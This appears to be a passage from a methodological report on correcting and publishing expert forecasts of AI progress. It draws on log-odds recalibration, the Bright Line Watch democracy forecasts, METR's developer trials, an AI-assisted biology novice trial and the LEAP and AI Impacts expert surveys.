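### Correcting a probability

Improving the forecasters would be better than correcting their answers, but according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, training people to be well calibrated has turned out to be difficult. The usual alternative is to adjust the numbers afterwards, on the scale of log-odds. The log-odds of a probability, written logit(p), is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. The correction is a straight line on this scale:

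logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. The number a moves every forecast in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = 1, the odds are multiplied by 2.72, so the experts' 8.6% becomes about 20% and the superforecasters' 2.3% becomes 6%. Working with odds keeps the result between 0% and 100%, which simply adding 12 points to every forecast would not.

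The number b moves the forecasts away from 50% or toward it. A group's average often needs to move away from 50%, as *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* explains, because the members know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of two experts has seen a different piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but somebody who had seen both pieces would say 84%, which is what the average becomes when b is 2.

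Stretching is risky on a panel with out-of-date knowledge, because it helps only if the group is already on the right side of 50%. With b = 2 and a = 0, the experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad falls to 0.9%. Correcting a panel on the wrong side of 50% requires changing a, and the organiser has to know whether to raise or lower it.

### How many results a correction needs

An organiser can't estimate a from the tournament's four AI results. All four events happened, so a larger a always fits them better, and the best fit would turn every forecast into 100%. Estimating a requires some questions where the event happened and some where it didn't.

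For independent events that happen about 20% of the time, 25 results determine a to within about 1. If the estimate is 1, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the corrected Olympiad forecast anywhere from 8.6% to 41%. With 100 results, that forecast would lie between 14% and 29%. Estimating b takes more results, and the forecasts must cover the whole scale, since a panel that always answers around 10% gives no information about how to correct a forecast of 70%. AI results are seldom independent, so an organiser needs even more of them. Adding experts doesn't make up for having too few results, because a thousand people's forecasts of one event are all scored against the same outcome.

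An organiser can correct an expert's estimate of a quantity for a measured lag without any resolved forecasts. The correction requires the age of the expert's information, which comes from dated seed questions, and a measured rate of growth. For the senior programmer, the correction factor was 2.4 to 3.4. If she thinks the best system's horizon is two hours, the corrected figure is 4.8 to 6.7 hours. If she thinks AI completes 30% of a set of tasks, multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 50% to 59%, provided the simple form of METR's curve holds for those tasks.

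An organiser who takes the value of *a* from the same panel's past errors shouldn't also apply a lag correction, because those errors already include the effect of the lag.

### A working correction from politics

Bright Line Watch regularly asks political scientists how likely various threats to American democracy are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares their past answers with what happened. It covers 69 events, all plainly bad for democracy, each forecast by an average of 254 experts. The average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events occurred.

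Little drew a curve through the past forecasts and results, then used it to convert each stated probability into a corrected one. The table gives the average squared error, which is the Brier score.

| | As stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. Always saying 22%, the share of events that happened, would score 0.17, which is harder to beat. The experts' uncorrected median did no better than that. Nobody knew the 22% beforehand, but the corrected median clearly beats it, so the experts had real knowledge about which events were more likely. Their probabilities were off overall, but they ranked the events well. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did.

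The correction therefore lowers some forecasts much more than others. It cuts a median of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, but barely changes very high forecasts. Little used a flexible curve. A straight line through those two published corrections on the log-odds scale gives a of about −1.8 and b of about 1.7, and also leaves a forecast of 93% unchanged.

The improvement to 0.10 is probably somewhat overstated. It comes from the same 69 events used to fit the curve, and Little describes no test on events left out of the fit. The outcomes are also related, since many depended on the same few politicians.

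Bright Line Watch still uses the method in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which gives corrected forecasts for six events and plots the raw medians beside them. One event was that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. The corrected expert forecast was 14%, compared with 17% on Metaculus and 26% to 42% from three AI forecasting systems.

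A correction can become wrong if the world changes after it is fitted. The past forecasts came from surveys up to 2024. Of 37 possible events that Bright Line Watch and Metaculus were tracking for 2025 and 2026, 11 had already happened by August 2026, with more than four months left. The earlier 22% came from a different list of events, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, if bad events have become more common, a correction for old pessimism may now push forecasts too low.

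### Steinhardt's contest

A similar change occurred in AI forecasting. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt asked Hypermind's superforecasters to predict the best scores on two difficult benchmarks in June 2022. Planned Obsolescence gives the results.

| | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

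The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. This was somewhat understandable, because the benchmark's creators had written that progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

In mid-2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for July 2023, and they went much better, with the MATH and MMLU results both falling near the middle of his forecasts. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, so his guess was slightly too high. He guessed slightly too low on MMLU, where the result was at the 66th percentile.

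Correcting Steinhardt's second forecasts for the first year's errors would have made them less accurate. The first-year MATH forecast of 13% was 1.9 too low on the log-odds scale, and adding 1.9 to a correct forecast of 70% would raise it to 94%. The first year's errors also differed in size, since the MMLU forecast was only 0.5 too low. Forecasters who have just been badly wrong often adjust on their own, and adding a statistical correction then corrects for the same error twice.

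Forecasters had also overestimated AI progress in some areas before the contest. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning experts whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. When AI Impacts asked again in mid-2022, the experts thought that tasks such as writing a high-school history essay were years away, but ChatGPT could do them a few months later. AI Digest's volunteers, who mostly guessed too low for 2025, guessed seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. All these errors concern what AI can do by itself.

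### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a study by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. A random half could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

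Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict those shares. The table shows the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report, and the ratios are calculated from them.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
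| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with it than without it. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions from the survey, using a rule that rewards accurate and precise ranges. The 15 best scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None were virologists, although the virologists knew the laboratory work best.

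The virologists' main mistake was overestimating what novices could do without AI. They thought nearly a third would manage the tasks with only the internet, about five times the true share. Their forecasts implied the smallest relative effect of AI of any group, a one-third increase in the success rate. The differences between the groups are uncertain because only 17 virologists took part. But an organiser who scored only the "with AI" column would conclude that virologists had the most inflated view of AI, when theirs may have been the least inflated.

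Because so few people succeeded, the trial gives a firmer estimate of the success rate than of AI's effect on it. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a long-run rate of about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 that the forecasters expected. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks (three core and two others) estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore quite plausible, and the trial can't rule out a large one.

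The participants' experience helps explain why good benchmark scores didn't carry over. They had to find the right materials in an inventory without being told which ones they needed, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

The correction that seemed reasonable for the Olympiad, a = 1, would raise the forecast here from 27% to 50%, almost ten times the actual result. After learning the results, the forecasters instead revised downward. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These estimates rely heavily on a single trial of older models, so they could be too low.

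### The programmers' trial

METR's trial of experienced programmers produced a similar surprise. Before the result was public, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast how much AI would change the time a task took. They had detailed information about the design, the software projects and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists' average forecast was 61 minutes with AI, and the machine-learning specialists' was 62. Both were further from the actual figure of 119 minutes than the programmers' own forecast of 76. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* gives a 95% confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes for the actual figure.

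METR paid the outside forecasters for accuracy, but acknowledges in a footnote that the payment rule was not proper. They forecast how many times faster the work would be with AI, and most could earn up to $50 × (1 − squared error), with nothing deducted below zero. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI makes no difference (a factor of 1) and a 40% chance that it triples the speed (a factor of 3). She can expect $10.80 if she answers 1.8, her true average, but $30 if she answers 1, because the payment is zero for any error of 1 or more. The rule probably made little difference to the overall result, since the average forecast was too optimistic by less than 1. METR could have fixed the rule just by raising the base payment.

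The programmers forecast the effect of AI poorly but everything else quite well. The times they predicted for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. As with the political scientists, the order of their forecasts was informative even though the level was wrong.

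The researchers found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The projects were large and old, and the programmers knew them extremely well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation, or didn't follow the project's style rules. Such a solution might pass an automatic benchmark, but someone on the project would still have to finish it.

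A correction based on this trial would have gone out of date within months. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025. Its estimates suggested that AI saved programmers time instead of slowing them down, and the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

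METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which removes that choice. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using its older model, Opus 4.6, got in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up from one AI model to another. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't provide the missing estimate of how much AI helps in total.

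Surveys can't replace measurements of actual output. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the public results of their work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. METR hopes to repeat the survey with the same respondents, which would let it compare their forecasts with their later reports, but not with their actual output.

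### An underestimate of a practical effect

An organiser cannot simply correct forecasts of benchmark scores upwards and forecasts of practical effects downwards, because experts sometimes underestimate practical effects too. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, was well above what Ryan Greenblatt had expected. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty.

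This underestimate is less certain than the errors in the two trials. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also measured it with benchmark scores, so the estimate may be a poor guide to messier work. In informal polls about the same effect, the company's own staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, and many of their guesses were probably too high. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

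| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (AI experts) | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified score, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Novices completing laboratory tasks with AI | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| Programmers' time with AI, early 2025 (machine-learning specialists) | 38% less | 19% more | Too high |
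| Acceleration at Anthropic (Greenblatt) | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times | Probably too low |

### When to correct

A lag correction is safe when the organiser has measured the lag, the quantity grows at a known rate and the expert hasn't yet seen the new results. Even then, it is better to show her those results and ask again.

A statistical correction needs more evidence, with dozens of past results at the very least, including some events that happened and some that didn't. The past questions should be of the same kind as the new one and look equally far ahead, and similar people should have answered them with similar information. The organiser should fit the correction on the earlier results and check that it improves the score on the later ones, which is a harder test than Little's and closer to how the correction will be used. Hardly any AI panel has a record like that. Until a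 panel does, its organiser can publish the raw forecasts alongside the panel's past scores, without estimating a and b.

Past error on benchmark forecasts doesn't show how to correct a forecast of a practical effect when the effect depends on things the benchmark leaves out, such as a beginner's practical skill or a reviewer's standards. Many questions combine a benchmark result with a practical effect, and the organiser can ask about the two separately. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will reach 90% on a bug-fixing benchmark by next year. She gives a 40% chance that a company's senior programmers will accept its work as often as a junior's if it reaches that score, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which makes 16% overall. If her panel has a long record of benchmark forecasts that gives a = 1, the 20% becomes 40% and the total becomes 22%. Applying the same correction directly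 to the 16% would give 34%, because it would also raise her estimate of what the senior programmers will accept, and the benchmark record contains no information about that.

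## Repeating the survey and dating its results

An organiser needs dozens of past results before correcting a panel's forecasts, and can collect them by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its expert panel, LEAP, which it plans to survey about once a month for at least three years. Some of LEAP's forecasts went out of date within weeks, so readers need to know when the experts made them.

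### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

Each survey has five or six questions. For an event, respondents give a probability. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. They see the rules for settling the question and a baseline value where one exists, and they give their reasons. Outside data settle some questions, and the panel's later answers settle others, including the scenario question that drew criticism.

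The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. For a full year of surveys, experts earn $2,000 and superforecasters earn $1,000, while members of the public earn $8 per survey. There are extra prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. If everybody completed 12 surveys a year, the fees would total about $870,000, not including prizes or staff costs.

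Even so, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, although the next drop was only 4%. The people who joined also differed from the institute's target group. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the target group, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main conclusions didn't change. But if the company staff who declined knew more about unreleased systems than those who joined, weighting can't supply that missing knowledge.

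### What a median leaves out

Experts disagree with each other, and each is also uncertain. Murphy and colleagues measure both with a standard identity:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Across all the questions that allowed a range, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them made up 51%. On one question, the share of American work hours that people would do with help from generative AI in 2030, the median answer was 18% and the combined forecasts had a standard deviation of 22 points. That spread combines an expert's own uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the differences between experts, with one of about 15. (The total is 22 rather than 31 because variances add but standard deviations don't.) Someone who consults a single expert therefore misses about half the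 variance, even if that expert gives an honest range.

The work-hours question also had a wrong baseline. Respondents saw a figure of 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. They had expected the share to double from the baseline they were shown, but it grew only about 1.4 times from the corrected one. Their forecast was too low even though they overestimated growth, and an organiser who saw only that the forecast was too low might conclude that they were pessimistic about adoption.

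### A coding forecast overtaken within weeks

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

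That score alone is weak evidence. A reader commented under the institute's post that the benchmark had only 15 problems. The four best models had each solved one when the institute asked the question, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A forecast of 14% is about two problems. Solving five out of 15 is consistent with a long-run success rate from 12% to 62%.

The problems also change over time, and a high score on any set counts. Suppose the best models solve 20% of such problems on average. They have a 16% chance of solving at least five on one set of 15, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once on four different sets. The highest score on a small, changing benchmark therefore depends partly on luck, so organisers should name one set or require an average over several.

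According to Todd, the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025, which luck is unlikely to explain. If that was eight problems out of 15, the long-run success rate was probably between 27% and 79%, well above the 14% the median expert had expected for 2026.

A quarter of the superforecasters had forecast at least 60% by 2030. A reader who saw the spread of forecasts, and not just the median, would have known that a score far above 33% was plausible.

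### The growth rate inside a forecast

The doubling time of about seven months implied by LEAP's time-horizon forecasts, from its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, comes from a simple formula. If B is the baseline, F the forecast and t the time between them, the implied doubling time is

D = t × ln 2 / ln(F / B)

The baseline for the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months remained until the end of 2026. The median expert's 3.4 hours is 2.27 times the baseline, or 1.18 doublings, so the doubling time is 8.4 / 1.18 = 7.1 months.

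| | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Todd | 6 hours | 4.2 months |
| Continuation of a four-month doubling | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

The experts' rate is almost exactly the seven months that Kwa and colleagues published in early 2025. This suggests that experts who get the current level may still apply an old rate. They could have known the rate was out of date, because METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already mentioned that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend, and METR's January 2026 figures confirmed that it was.

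The experts' written reasons would be the best test of this explanation, but the institute's summary of the survey includes none for the time-horizon forecasts. Todd has published his own reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year, and his 6-hour forecast fits that account. However, he is only one panellist, and he gave his explanation afterwards.

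The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, which counts against the old-rate explanation. At a steady seven months per doubling, that horizon would arrive in September 2027. A date of 2030 implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, depending on whether it means the start or end of the year, which is much slower than any rate METR has published for the whole series. Perhaps many experts expected progress to slow sharply. Or they may not have checked that their answer about when the horizon would reach a certain length agreed with their answer about how long it would be by a certain date. The organiser could find out by asking how many months the next doubling will take and showing respondents what their answer implies for both questions.

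The 1.5-hour baseline was also out of date. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd dates that result to April, and METR warns that it may measure models long after their release or not at all. The baseline was therefore the best published measurement, but possibly only half of what the best existing model could do. If the experts had started from 3.1 hours and expected the same growth, they would have said 7 hours. The baseline and the expected growth rate both seem to have been too low, and the low baseline could account for as large a gap as the low growth rate does.

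### Asking the same people again

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question for the first time. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, panellists used the Technological Richter Scale to estimate how much AI will matter in 2040. The writer Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9.

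Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Since these averages cover the same people, newcomers can't have caused the rise, whereas changes in the OECD's panel did cause its numeracy ratings to fall. Some people's forecasts changed much more than the averages did, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

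LEAP is a monthly survey, but it covers a new topic each time, so it doesn't update each question monthly. After the survey on timelines it covered major risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the benefits of AI were to follow. Nine months is more than two doublings at the four-month rate. An organiser who wants to track changing views should keep two or three questions about current benchmarks in every survey and rotate the rest.

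### Surveys that come out late

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of AI. Its surveys are larger than LEAP but much less frequent, and most respondents are new each time. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had estimated the year before.

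AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest survey, which collected answers in December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. In those 21 months, time horizons would grow 38-fold if they doubled every four months and 8-fold if they doubled every seven.

Todd gives an example of how such a delay can make a survey's results out of date. In December 2024, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey, OpenAI claimed that an AI had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody has formally validated the proof, which Todd says could take several years, so the forecast could still be right. But a reader who saw it that September would have had no reason to think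 it described what researchers believed at the time.

### How the milestone forecasts did

The forecasts in the earlier AI Impacts surveys are old enough to check against what has happened since. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. It finds that the 352 experts expected six of them too early and six too late, and predicted the date for the essay exactly.

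In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked the same questions in the same words. This time, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% ranges.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the experts answered. It had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. It had written simple sorting programs and grouped unfamiliar objects in 2021, but they expected both by 2025. AI Impacts had kept these milestones so that the surveys would match, and they unintentionally served as seed questions.

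Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something AI had already done. Alexander tested this with five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years, so this assumption can't fully explain their late forecasts.

Grading the forecasts involves judgement. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but not when he grades the 2022 one. Counting them as achieved in both would make the 2022 forecasts look worse.

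Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Experts may choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something moderately hard, whatever year it is. A repeated survey makes this measurable:

shift = (new forecast date − old forecast date) / years between the surveys

The shift is the number of years the predicted date moves later, divided by the number of years between surveys. A shift of 0 means that experts still name the same year, and a shift of 1 means that they still expect the event to be equally far away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, a shift of 0.5. A positive shift can be reasonable, because someone who sees the same chance of a breakthrough every year should keep moving the date later as long as nothing happens. It is suspicious if AI has made obvious progress on the task between surveys.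 Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the shift describes the field rather than particular people.

### Results that arrive before the deadline

Some of LEAP's forecasts have also been too low. Its first median forecast for FrontierMath was 75% by 2030, and Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, apart from company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic.

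The early results exaggerate this pattern. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. Counting misses before the deadline will therefore turn up mostly underestimates, even if the panel errs equally often in both directions. The FrontierMath forecast was still badly wrong, but a fair tally of the panel's bias should include only questions whose deadlines have passed. The organiser can report the early misses separately.

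### What to print beside the number

Every published result should include the dates of the first and last answers. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the survey of economists and others by Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Time horizons could double in that time, so a single date for the whole survey would be misleading. Storing the date of each answer also helps. If an important result comes out halfway through, as Mythos did, the organiser can compare the answers given before and after it.

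When a report combines several sources, each needs its own date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, dates one AI company's forecasts to 16 June, another's to between 7 and 27 July, and the comparison figures from Metaculus to 11 August. It also gives 19 August as the date when staff checked which questions had been settled.

The organiser should name the strongest models available when people answered, and state both when the source published each baseline and when the model behind it came out. For LEAP's time-horizon question, a note that METR had not yet measured Mythos would have warned everyone that 1.5 hours might be too low.

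A new result should sometimes trigger a new round, but not every time a company releases a model, or the panel would never rest. A simple test is how much of the expected growth has already happened. If C is the new record, the share is

share used = ln(C / B) / ln(F / B)

By 8 May, 7% of the way through the forecast period, the 80% time horizon had already reached 89% of its forecast growth. It would be reasonable to repeat a question when half the forecast growth happens in the first quarter of the period. The organiser then needs to repeat only that question, which takes each expert a few minutes. A change in a benchmark's problems or counting rules should also lead to a new round, because the old forecast may be about something that will no longer be measured.

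An expiry date protects readers when the next round is late. The AI Futures Project, for example, intends to update its forecasts regularly, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that other work and changes to its model delayed that edition. To set the date, the organiser chooses the largest error that readers can tolerate, as a factor k:

shelf life = D × log₂ k

If the time horizon doubles every four months, an estimate of its current value will be out by a factor of 1.5 after 2.3 months and by a factor of 2 after four. These periods run from the date of the baseline, not from publication. By this rule, the AI Impacts survey's description of current systems had gone out of date about 17 months before anyone could read it. Opinions about 2040 can stay current for longer, since those in LEAP changed only slightly in nine months, but they also need an expiry date.

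A survey report should give the spread of the experts' answers alongside the median. On LEAP's question about whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the median expert said 60%, while a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. If respondents gave ranges, the report should also include the typical expert's own range and label it clearly, because it measures that expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. The two can look alike. On work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, and the median expert's own range ran from 9% to 28%.

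Reports of a forecast should also include the respondents' reservations about it. In February 2026 the institute published LEAP forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, and the institute's summary called the superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of them thought such a win would mean little. The human score to beat dated from 2024, many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where AI has a data advantage, and with several systems tested every two weeks, one might eventually beat that score by luck.

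The complaint is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the matter. The summary did say that people debated the significance of the milestone, but the reasons appeared only in the full report, which fewer people read. One more sentence in the summary would have been enough to fix this.

Good Judgment's post also went out of date. It said that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, but in July the institute found that AI had probably caught up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that this means the difference was too small to detect statistically. On a separate test that summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be due to chance. By August, these results had made a forecast of 2028 look cautious,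 though it had looked bullish in February.

For the question about junior programmers, the published result could look like this. All the answers are invented.

> Eleven experts estimated the probability that an AI system on general sale on 1 March 2027 could match junior programmers on these 100 tasks. Their median was 40%. The middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 65%, and the full range was 5% to 85%. The six AI specialists' median was 55%, and the five domain experts' median was 30%. They answered from 1 to 5 March, after a briefing on results known on 26 February. The main reservation came from four experts, who doubted that any result on newer code would hold for the two companies with very old code. The estimate does not cover systems released after 1 March 2027; the full report lists the strongest systems on sale and their release dates. The estimate expires on 1 May 2027, when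 the test results are due, and the results should replace it if they appear earlier.
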